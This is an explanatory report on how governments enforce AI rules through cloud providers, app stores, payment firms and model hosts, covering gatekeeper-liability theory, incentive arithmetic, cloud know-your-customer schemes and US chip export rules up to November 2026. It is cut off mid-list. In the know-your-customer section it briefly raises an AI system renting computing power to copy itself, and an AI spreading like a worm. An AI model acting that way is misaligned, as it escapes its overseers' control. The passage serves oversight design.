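# Enforcing AI rules through cloud providers, app stores, payment firms and model hosts

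## What is enforcement through private intermediaries?

In enforcement through private intermediaries, a government applies rules by acting on one company to change what another company or its customers do. In July 2026, for example, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu wrote to Apple and Google about 13 AI apps that could make fake nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. Other companies had made the apps, but Apple and Google offered them in their app stores and, as TechSpot reported, took a share of what users paid. Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove the apps, stop handling payments for the developers and regularly check for replacements.

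The *target* is the developer or user whose conduct the government wants to change. The *intermediary* is a company whose service the target needs, such as computing, distribution, payment or hosting. An intermediary is also a *gatekeeper* if it can prevent the misconduct by withholding that service. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the word this sense in 1986, with accountants and lawyers in mind. Many intermediaries are not gatekeepers. For example, a website that earns all its money from advertising loses little when a card network drops it.

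### From the chip to the user

An AI product depends on services from several companies, each of which has a different view of the product. For example, a small developer might build a face-swapping app around an image model that someone else has published.

The computing behind an AI system starts with a chip maker, which knows who bought its chips, how many, and where it shipped them. The chip maker can refuse a sale but learns little after shipping the chips. Engineers have proposed chips that someone could slow down or switch off remotely, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware-based enforcement as still largely theoretical.

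Most small developers rent their chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider has at least billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. From these it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The provider can suspend the customer's account, limit its use of chips or refuse to run the model. In the face-swapping case, the provider would see a modest image model on a few rented processors, as it would with many harmless services.

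The image model itself probably came from a model host, a site like Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models. The host can see the files, the uploader's description and the download count, and it can delete the model or close the uploader's account. But it can't control copies that people have already downloaded, and someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a home computer doesn't need a cloud provider, app store or payment firm. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports an argument that capable open-weight models have made control through computing partly obsolete for this reason.

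An app store can see an app's code, listing, user reviews and, if the store handles payments, sales. It can refuse the app, remove it or expel the developer. But much of an AI app's behaviour depends on a model running on a remote server, and the listing may reveal nothing about it. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores by hand and found that 109 could produce fake nudes of real people. The publication Indicator, which reported the study, says the apps are marketed as playful photo editors.

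A payment firm knows the merchant's name and bank account, the size and timing of payments, and how often customers dispute them, but it never sees the pictures the software produces. If the firm closes the account, payments stop, but the software keeps running until the developer runs out of money, or longer if the developer finds another processor.

Search engines, advertising platforms and insurers are outside this chain but can serve the same purpose. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, sorts the enforcement points by what they control: distribution, access to AI capability, revenue, or, for insurers, the transfer of risk. He argues that a company that must declare how people use its AI system has an interest in declaring an easy mix of uses, and that cloud logs and app-store data can expose the real mix. The intermediary also has to know which firm is behind each account,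 or a firm that fails a check can split its product into several and start again. deVadoss supports the scheme with proofs and synthetic data, but nobody has yet tried it on a real deployment.

### Three parties instead of two

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes a general model for arrangements like these. It adds a third party to the usual picture of regulation as a relationship between a rule-maker and a rule-taker. In the model, written R→I→T, the regulator (R) adopts a rule, and the intermediary (I) acts on the target (T) on the regulator's behalf or alongside it.

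Their category of intermediary is wider than the one that matters for AI, and includes auditors, charities, international organisations and even states. A regulator and an intermediary may have a formal contract or an entirely tacit relationship, as when an agency writes a disclosure rule because it expects campaigners to use what companies disclose. Intermediaries also tell regulators which rules are unworkable, and they can slant that advice towards rules that suit themselves.

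On this account, regulators turn to an intermediary because it has something they lack, which may be operational capacity (above all, access to the target), expertise, independence or legitimacy. AI intermediaries have some of these more than others. Their main strength is access, since the target already has an account with them. Their expertise varies, because a cloud provider understands computing workloads but a card network has no particular insight into image models. Cloud providers look the least independent. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading AI developers either ran their own data centres or had close partnerships with the companies that did, as OpenAI had with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Legitimacy is also a weakness, since an app store's review team, for example, has no public mandate to decide what is lawful. Abbott and colleagues stress in a companion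 article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), that much depends on who selects the intermediary and how. For AI, governments mostly use whichever companies the developers already rely on.

### Firms that police other firms

In the closest precedent, US agencies require large companies in other industries to police the businesses they deal with. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, calls these companies "enforcer-firms". They must write inspection rights into their contracts, look for violations, and pressure or punish the businesses they catch.

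Van Loo's main point is that an enforcer-firm has much more power than a hired auditor, because it can stop doing business with the smaller company, which can be devastating. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, required Facebook to hire an outside auditor for its privacy practices. The auditor's chief sanction was to refuse to sign the report, and Facebook could have responded by hiring a different auditor.

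One of his cases involves Capital One, a credit-card issuer that hired a call centre whose staff misdescribed add-on products to customers with low credit scores. Consumers paid about $140 million for the products over two years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found nothing wrong with the bank's script, but it penalised the bank $25 million for failing to supervise the call centre and barred it from recovering the money from any contractor. Capital One also had to submit a supervision policy for approval, and the policy had to include on-site audits and a right to end the contract. Citibank went further and reviewed recorded sales calls, but it still had to pay $35 million because the telemarketers knew which calls would be reviewed and used a misleading script on the others.

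Enforcing rules through private companies gives agencies a great deal of extra labour. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the CFPB had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. But companies do not always enforce the rules sincerely. In one FTC lawsuit, a company's representative reassured a telemarketer about the warnings it had sent, explaining that now "nobody can say that I never told them lol". Van Loo thinks the model is too new and too little studied to endorse.

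His reasoning fits some AI intermediaries better than others. An app store resembles his enforcer-firm, since a small developer depends on Apple far more than Apple depends on the developer. A cloud provider that serves a leading AI company is closer to the auditor who fears losing a client, because the AI company may be one of its largest customers and cutting it off would mean losing a lot of revenue.

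### Four levers

A government can make an intermediary act by statutory duty, liability, licence conditions or informal pressure.

A statutory duty is an obligation that legislation places directly on the intermediary. In the US, for example, an online provider with actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving images of child sexual abuse must report it to a national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible. Chiu (2026) invoked this duty in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a letter to Meta, after researchers counted 332 such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, 298 of which led to AI image or video apps. The duty would apply to Meta even though it had made neither the images nor the apps.

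Liability makes the intermediary pay when its service helps the target break the law. California's rule on sexual deepfakes applies to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids their creation, and a 2025 law lets victims sue third parties who help, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Lawmakers often soften liability with a safe harbour, which protects intermediaries that meet stated conditions. The most common condition is notice and takedown, in which the intermediary removes material after someone reports it as unlawful. US copyright law has protected web hosts on these terms since 1998. Without a safe harbour, the intermediary has to guess how much care is enough. The FTC held Amazon responsible for purchases that children made inside other companies' apps, and a federal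 court agreed, although the developers set the prices and kept 70% of the money.

Governments can use licence conditions where a company needs official permission. For example, a government can approve an export of AI chips only if the buyer, such as a foreign cloud company, agrees to screen its own customers. The condition binds one company at a time, and the government can tighten it at renewal without passing a new law. Settlements like Capital One's have a similar effect, but they come after misconduct, while licence conditions are set before the business takes place.

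Informal pressure consists of official requests or threats without a binding order. After users of X had its Grok chatbot generate sexual images of real women and children, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove both apps until Elon Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). The senators had no power to order the removal. In August 2025, state attorneys general, who unlike the senators can sue, sent letters putting similar pressure on payment and search companies over deepfake pornography (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*).

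Officials often combine these levers. Chiu's letters to Apple and Google were requests, but they were backed by possible penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Which lever led a company to comply matters because the company can challenge an order in court, but if it quietly complies with a letter, a judge has nothing to review.

### Three aims

Governments enforce rules through intermediaries for three purposes. The first is political control of information, which means keeping people from reading or generating material the authorities see as a threat. China's chatbot rules are the main example. The second is denial, which means keeping a technology from a foreign rival, as US controls on advanced chips aim to do. The third is safety, which here means preventing harm to people from misuse or dangerous systems. It covers fake nudes, and would also cover a model that helped someone build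 a weapon.

The procedure can be the same in all three. An app store removes a banned news app the same way it removes a nudify app (software that makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs). Cloud rules show how easily one aim can blur into another. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, was meant to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a company to check who a customer is and sometimes what the service is for. Banks have long followed such rules to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the cloud rule to American customers so that the government could also spot safety risks at home.

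Success means different things for different goals, however. A censor may accept a filter that also blocks a good deal of harmless speech. Success in denying computing to a rival depends on the total it obtains, so small leaks matter less than large ones. For safety, a single user who gets through may be enough to do the harm, and the government is supposed to care if a rule shuts out thousands of lawful users.

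### Why governments take this route

The simplest reason is that there are far fewer intermediaries than developers. The Cornell and Georgetown researchers found 420 face-swapping apps in the two big stores, so a regulator can pursue hundreds of developers or write to the two stores. San Francisco has also pursued operators directly. Chiu's office sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites in 2024, and by June 2025 ten had closed. One operator, Briver LLC, had accepted a permanent injunction and $100,000 in penalties, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The lawsuit got results, but it took most of a year, and the websites' owners had hidden their identities. Chiu's office still needed help from intermediaries, tracing the first ten partly by contacting search and payment companies,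 as ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reported.

Existing law also points toward enforcement through intermediaries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Most of the rules they apply concern uses of AI, including what online platforms carry and what financial institutions rely on. Only the European Union and South Korea tie a duty to a property of the model. A banking or media regulator that has to deal with an AI problem already knows the intermediaries and has powers over them.

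Intermediaries also help regulators reach targets abroad. Some of the website operators that San Francisco sued were in the United Kingdom and Estonia, GZERO Media reported. A city attorney in California has little power over a small company in Tallinn, but Apple and Google have offices, staff and revenue in the state. This advantage lasts only while the target has no alternative to the intermediary. Cloud customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules or buy their own machines, which is why Heim and colleagues thought other governments would need to adopt their scheme too.

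## When does this kind of enforcement work in theory?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit the misconduct themselves but could have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. He set four conditions:

1. Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter serious misconduct.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to police it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
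4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, observed that the framework also fits many internet disputes. It fits AI too, where an intermediary often meets some of its conditions but not others.

### The conditions applied to AI

Direct penalties tend to fail against people who hide, live abroad or have no money. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, describes the obstacles that victims of personal-data misuse face. Investigators may need help from a foreign government that won't give it, there may be no extradition treaty, and a victim who wins in court may find that the wrongdoer owns nothing in the country. The operator of a nudify website can present all of these obstacles at once. The harm can also far exceed what the typical culprit could pay. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding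 Internet Service Providers Accountable*, cite estimates that put the damage from prominent computer worms and viruses in the billions of dollars.

By the same reasoning, Lichtman and Posner see no need for a special rule where the law can reach the wrongdoer, the wrongdoer can pay, and the companies involved can easily divide responsibility by contract. A leading AI developer has a known address and large assets, so a government can fine it directly. Acting through its cloud provider then needs another justification, such as what the provider can see or how fast it can act.

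A cloud provider already has good reason to shut out customers who pay with stolen cards, because it bears the loss. It has much less reason to shut out a customer who pays on time and makes fake nudes of strangers, because the harm falls on the people in the pictures. An app store that takes a commission on sales of nudify apps even profits from them. A legal duty to act would therefore make little difference to card fraud but a large difference to nudify services.

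AI intermediaries differ most in how reliably they can prevent misconduct. Training a very large model takes a great many advanced chips, which only a limited number of companies can rent out, while making a fake nude takes an open-weight model and a home computer. Zittrain's history includes a precedent for the second case, the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. The ruling had no practical effect on how people obtained and used such software, and newer file-sharing networks often had no central service to shut down. Zittrain expected the authorities to ask software authors next to write programs that could be recalled or changed after installation. Proposals for chips with a remote off-switch follow the same logic.

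When several intermediaries offer the same service, a wrongdoer needs to find only one that is careless. Hu proposes making individuals responsible for guarding the personal data they hold, but concedes that a data thief can go to people who are less vigilant or more corruptible. She replies that if many people refuse, they can still keep the thief from collecting enough data. For AI, this suggests that a duty on one model host achieves little unless other hosts have the same duty.

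Kraakman also required gatekeepers to be willing to act. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they monitor as a well-recognised flaw of the approach. A cloud provider asked to discipline its largest customer has this problem.

How hard it is to detect violations depends on how much the intermediary must learn. Zittrain summarises three roles that Kraakman distinguished. Whistleblowers report wrongdoing they notice to the authorities. Bouncers refuse people who fail simple criteria. Chaperones have a long, close relationship with a client and can both watch and influence what it does. A payment firm can easily act as a bouncer by checking merchants against a list. An app store may need to try out each app by hand, as the Cornell and Georgetown researchers did, which is feasible for a few hundred apps. A cloud provider asked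 to judge whether a customer is training a dangerous model would have to act as a chaperone, and the customer would have to show the provider code and data that are normally kept secret.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties. Lichtman and Posner, who favour holding internet providers liable for viruses, give an example where this harm is reason enough not to impose liability. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but this would invade its customers' privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls, so few people would want to make it liable for crank calls.

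Tuch calls gatekeeper liability "difficult if not impossible to justify" to policymakers who are already wary of it, because they would need proof that it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. No government has such proof for AI. But the conditions can at least rule out bad candidate gatekeepers, and simple arithmetic shows how a plausible one would respond to a penalty.

### One customer, one decision

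Suppose an intermediary earns an amount *m* from a customer, who will misuse the service with probability *p*. After a misuse, the government sanctions the intermediary with probability *q*, and the sanction costs it *F*. The expected cost of serving this customer is *q* × *p* × *F*. An intermediary that cares only about money therefore refuses when

*qpF* > *m*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer brings in $200 (*m*), the sanction for a misuse is $50,000 (*F*), and the government catches every misuse (*q* = 1). A customer with a 1% chance of misusing the service then exposes the intermediary to an expected sanction of $500, so the intermediary refuses them, although 99% of such customers are lawful. It would refuse anyone whose risk was above 0.4%, because at 0.4% the expected sanction equals the $200 the customer brings in.

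Suppose the government sanctions only one misuse in a thousand, so that *q* is 0.001. Even a customer who is certain to misuse the service then exposes the intermediary to an expected sanction of only $50, and the intermediary serves him. The same intermediary over-blocks when enforcement is strict and neglects abuse when enforcement is weak.

A single rule can also make a company turn away low-risk customers while keeping high-risk ones, because customers are worth different amounts. If every misuse brings a $50,000 sanction, the company turns away a $200 customer with a 1% risk and keeps a $1 million customer who is certain to break the rule once. A cloud provider with thousands of small accounts and one large AI developer is in roughly this position. A government could remove this difference in treatment by setting the sanction as a multiple of what the customer pays. With *q* at 1 and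 a sanction of twice the customer's payments, the company would refuse anyone more likely than not to misuse the service, regardless of account size.

An intermediary can also lower *q* by screening less if the law punishes only those who knew or should have known about a violation. Zittrain recounts two early American cases. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because the court believed, wrongly, that the company could not have screened it. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it did screen its message boards, and acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. In the model's terms, screening had raised *q*, which gave the company a reason to stop. Congress overturned the Prodigy ruling by statute in 1996 and protected services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

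Lichtman and Posner want courts to distrust any company that has arranged not to know. The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels propose another remedy. Gatekeepers would report mere suspicions to a regulator, as banks do under money-laundering rules, and would receive immunity if they reported in good faith. Tuch supports the idea but finds it hard to decide how broad the immunity should be. If it is narrow, a report can increase the gatekeeper's legal exposure by proving that it had seen warning signs, but if it is broad, the gatekeeper has little reason to keep checking after it reports. The same problem would arise if a cloud provider reported a suspicious training run.

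### Who pays for a wrongful refusal?

The formula counts a lawful customer whom the intermediary turns away only as a lost $200. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) bases its theory of internet providers' liability on this omission. Its worked example concerns strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm however careful it was.

Suppose a website owner wants to post photographs that are each worth 200 to her and have a 10% chance of infringing copyright. The penalty for posting an infringing photograph is 1,000, equal to the harm. She can choose between two filters that each cost 20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and never removes a lawful one. Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. An owner who runs her own server and faces the penalty herself gains on average 120 per photograph with A and 110 with B, so she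 chooses A, which is also better for society.

By contrast, a hosting company that stores the site for a fixed fee and faces the same penalty loses nothing when a lawful photograph disappears. It counts only the price of the filter and the expected penalties, which total 70 with A and 60 with B, so it chooses B. One lawful picture in ten still comes down, even though the penalty equals the harm, as economists recommend. Hamdani gives a real example of the same incentive. When the band Metallica sued Yale University in April 2000 over students' use of the music-sharing service Napster, Yale promptly blocked the service. This removed the lawsuit's risk and took little from Yale itself, since it was the students who lost Napster.

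A government could close the gap by making the intermediary bear a cost *w* for each wrongful refusal, perhaps as compensation to the customer. The intermediary now refuses only when

*qpF* > *m* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

When *w* is $400, the company serves the 1% customer under strict enforcement, because the expected sanction is $500 and refusing would cost $596.

| Illustrative case | *p* | *q* | *w* | Expected sanction | Expected cost of refusing | Decision |
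|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably lawful customer, strict enforcement | 1% | 1 | $0 | $500 | $200 | Refuse |
| Certain abuser, weak enforcement | 100% | 0.001 | $0 | $50 | $200 | Serve |
| Probably lawful customer, strict enforcement, compensation for wrongful refusal | 1% | 1 | $400 | $500 | $596 | Serve |
| Certain abuser, weak enforcement, compensation for wrongful refusal | 100% | 0.001 | $400 | $50 | $200 | Serve |

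The compensation protects lawful customers without protecting abusers, because the term (1 − *p*)*w* is zero when misuse is certain. But it does not reduce neglect, as the last row shows; that requires a higher *q* or *F*.

Lichtman and Posner disagree with Hamdani about the cause of the problem. They argue that any seller in a competitive market earns little from one more customer, yet nobody concludes that sellers in general should face less liability. They think the problem is that other people benefit when someone comes online, and they propose a subsidy that keeps marginal customers while leaving liability in place. They give the example of a restaurant that brings customers to its neighbours, which a city might reward with a tax break but would not excuse from health inspections.

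In the model, a subsidy of $400 per customer would also lead the intermediary to keep serving the 1% customer, since it would now lose $600 by refusing. But the intermediary would collect the subsidy for abusers too. If the government sanctioned 1% of misuses, the intermediary would face an expected sanction of $500 for serving a customer certain to be an abuser. It would refuse him under the compensation rule, where he is worth $200, but serve him under the subsidy, where he is worth $600.

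Hamdani's remedies depend on how the intermediary earns its money. Strict liability with reduced penalties works only for companies that lose income with every item they remove, such as auction sites that charge a percentage of each sale. By that test, it could suit an app store that takes a commission, but not a model host that stores files for free. For other companies, he suggests that a regulator or court set the required level of monitoring, so that a company that meets it has no reason to go further.

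### What happens to prices

An intermediary that faces a large expected sanction can raise its price instead of refusing customers. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that this may drive out lawful customers while abusers stay. Suppose one of 100 customers is certain to misuse the service, which would cost the intermediary $50,000. It has to charge each customer an extra $500 to cover the sanction. Students and hobbyists who don't value the service that much leave, while the abuser, who expects to make thousands of dollars from it, stays. If 50 lawful customers leave, the extra charge rises to $1,000 and more of them follow. If the same logic applies to AI hosting, strict liability could leave hosts with a larger share of the customers the rule was meant to exclude.

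Hamdani argues that higher liability also has a benefit, because it gives the intermediary a reason to monitor its customers and stop misconduct. If the intermediary can tell abusers from other customers, it can expel them without changing its price. Lichtman and Posner expect providers to charge risky users more and careful ones less, which also requires telling them apart.

### Screening a million customers

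Suppose a model host or cloud provider has a million customers, 100 of them malicious. It buys a screening tool that flags 90% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones. These numbers are illustrative, and many real tools would do worse.

The tool flags 90 of the 100 malicious customers. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 lawful ones, which is 9,999 people. Although the tool classifies most customers correctly, fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,089 it flags are malicious, because malicious customers are so rare.

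A flagged customer has a 0.89% chance of being malicious, so under strict enforcement and the earlier numbers the expected sanction is about $446. That is more than $200, so under the refusal rule an intermediary that bears no cost for wrongful refusals closes all 10,089 flagged accounts. If it must pay $400 in compensation for each wrongful refusal, refusing becomes more expensive than serving, and it keeps all 10,089 accounts. This protects the 9,999 lawful customers, but the screening then removes none of the 90 malicious ones.

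Having staff review every flagged account does better than either. If the staff are as accurate as the tool and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, they will pick out 81 of the 90 abusers and about 100 of the lawful customers. Nearly half of those on this shorter list are abusers, and the intermediary would refuse everyone on it whether or not wrongful refusals cost it anything. At $50 per review, the check costs about $504,000 and saves about $4 million in sanctions. If the government punishes only one misuse in a thousand, the saving falls to about $4,000, and no company would pay for the check out of self-interest.

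The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is important. The second check removes far fewer false alarms if the tool and the reviewers are misled by the same innocent feature, such as a foreign address or an unusual but lawful use of an image model. Reviews may also require the intermediary to read private material.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out reputation. A company may drop a harmless customer because a newspaper is about to run a story, or keep a customer because the public likes it, and neither decision depends much on *q* or *F*.

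The model also leaves out politics. It assumes that sanctions follow misuse, but an official who controls a company's export licences, contracts or merger approvals can threaten it with losses far above $50,000 without showing that anyone misused anything. The company then has to estimate how displeased the official is, and lawful conduct no longer protects its customers.

Competition could make this kind of enforcement work better or worse. Hamdani discusses the view that providers who block too much will lose customers to those who don't, which would discourage wrongful refusals. He thinks competition reduces this problem in some markets but doesn't eliminate it. Customers who can easily switch providers are also harmed less by a refusal, but so are abusers, and the least careful intermediary may end up with most of the abusers.

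Finally, the model treats *p* and the tool's accuracy as fixed, but abusers change their behaviour once they know what the tool looks for. If they disguise themselves so well that it catches only 10 of the 100, the intermediary still flags the same 9,999 lawful customers, and only about 1 flagged account in 1,000 is malicious.

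## What can cloud providers enforce?

Cloud providers have considerable power over AI developers because they can stop supplying computing at any time, whereas a chip maker can only refuse the initial sale. Training the most advanced models takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost so much to build that many developers rent the chips instead. A developer that loses its provider has few others to try, so for projects of this size cloud providers come close to meeting Kraakman's condition of reliable prevention.

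### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues sort what a provider could do for a government into four roles:

- A *securer* protects the models and data on its machines against theft and attack.
- A *record keeper* stores basic facts about its customers, such as how much computing each one has used.
- A *verifier* checks who the customers are and whether their reports are true. If a law made developers report training runs above a certain size, the provider could confirm the size.
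- An *enforcer* limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. It could refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

Airlines already have a similar mix of duties. Governments require them to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

Providers will probably accept some of these roles more readily than others. They benefit from being good securers, because customers don't want their models stolen, and they already keep records for billing. As a verifier or enforcer, a provider may have to act against a paying customer. If that customer is a leading AI company, the provider depends on it financially, as Tuch describes.

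Heim and colleagues think governments need verifiers because they rely heavily on AI companies' own reports, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. Heim and colleagues count a company such as Meta, which supplies computing to its own AI teams, as a provider, so that a developer could not escape the rules by training in-house, but Meta would then be checking on itself. They do not count services that sell access to a finished model, so the scheme would not cover someone who misused another company's chatbot.

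### What a provider can learn from its bills

Providers bill for AI computing by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. As Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out, a provider can convert these hours into a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), the usual measure of how much computing went into a model. The formula is

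total FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the largest training runs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 79 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $160 million, and no provider could overlook a customer who spent that much.

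The provider can also use the bill to calculate a firm upper limit on the customer's computation. No chip exceeds its peak speed, so a customer who has used fewer than 28 million H100-hours cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP at this precision. Above 28 million hours, the provider needs more information, because the customer may have trained one enormous model, trained a hundred small ones, or used a finished model to answer users' questions.

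Some customer activity shows up in technical data about the hardware. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging results. Serving a finished model to users spreads the work over small groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. A provider can measure network traffic and power use without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably tell training from serving, but this is a judgement about feasibility, and they list making the methods hard to fool as an unsolved problem.

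Bills and hardware data don't reveal the training data or any safety tests. Heim and colleagues hope further research on "confidential computing" will help. This technology lets a chip process data in a sealed area and certify what ran there, so a customer might prove that it had run a test without showing the provider its code.

### A know-your-customer scheme for computing

US export controls originally covered chips but not rented computing. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, concluded that they did not apply to computing power supplied through the cloud. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So when the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a Chinese company could still rent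 the same chips, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited support for the remote use of restricted chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim argued against a ban because they expected American providers to lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They also thought that renting out computing was easier to control than selling chips. Nobody can recall an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. But a provider can see how much computing a customer uses, and can reduce it or cut it off if the risk changes.

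Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for cloud providers. The government would set a threshold, measured in total operations, high enough to exclude developers who were not working on the most advanced models, and would revise it as training methods became more efficient. Once a customer's use reached the threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, and the government could make it deny access to entities of concern. They also suggested an export rule to stop companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, from renting computing above the threshold.

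A high threshold avoids many of the false alarms that come with screening a million customers, because very few customers spend $160 million on one project and staff can examine each of them individually. But providers would ignore everyone below the threshold. Egan and Heim also leave the computing used to run models as a question for later policy.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly because an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself.

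### From a proposal to a binding rule

The US government first wanted cloud companies to identify their customers because of malicious cyber activity. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for this on 19 January 2021, and the department published its proposal three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal also carried out parts of Executive Order 14110, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

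A proposed U.S. rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. It would also have required providers to tell the government when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. Neither duty would have applied to American customers.

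The proposal never became binding. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted. That entry is based on a copy from March 2025, but there is no sign that the department has issued a final rule since. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the AI reporting duty.

The government next attached know-your-customer conditions to chip licences when it relaxed its policy on selling certain AI chips to China in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on licence applications they would previously have refused. The policy covers chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. TPP is a chip's peak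 speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

To get a licence, an exporter must require the final recipient of the chips to screen its own customers, so that nobody on a US prohibited list or with ties to a foreign military gains unauthorised remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security also calls for a list of remote users who are in, or have ties to, eight named places.

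This arrangement depends on several companies in turn. BIS controls the exporter's licence, the exporter has a contract with a buyer in China, and the buyer is supposed to turn away customers who work for the Chinese military. If the buyer doesn't, BIS can refuse the next licence, but it can't get the chips back. In 2023, Egan and Heim described this weakness of selling chips.

BIS was also cautious about chips already abroad. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with a parent in China, a requirement since 2023. But data centres that might already have received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under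 export controls (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, 2026). The administration issued its own rule before the bill became law.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued the rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the government collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

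A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, concerns cloud providers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its terms in detail. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Computing is significant when its combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000.

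Suppose a data centre in Japan plans to rent 1,000 H100s to an AI company in Beijing. The chips have a combined TPP of about 16 million, so a supplier who knows about the plan needs a licence to send them. If the Beijing company wanted only 500, the total would be about 8 million and § 744.24 would not apply.

The rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that are used in certain ways. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, though news summaries have described it that way. In effect, the government makes chip suppliers ask data centres about their customers. Suppliers cannot safely avoid asking, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and allows that awareness to be inferred from a deliberate failure to find out. Lichtman and Posner wanted courts to take the same view of companies that arrange not to know.

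Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid:

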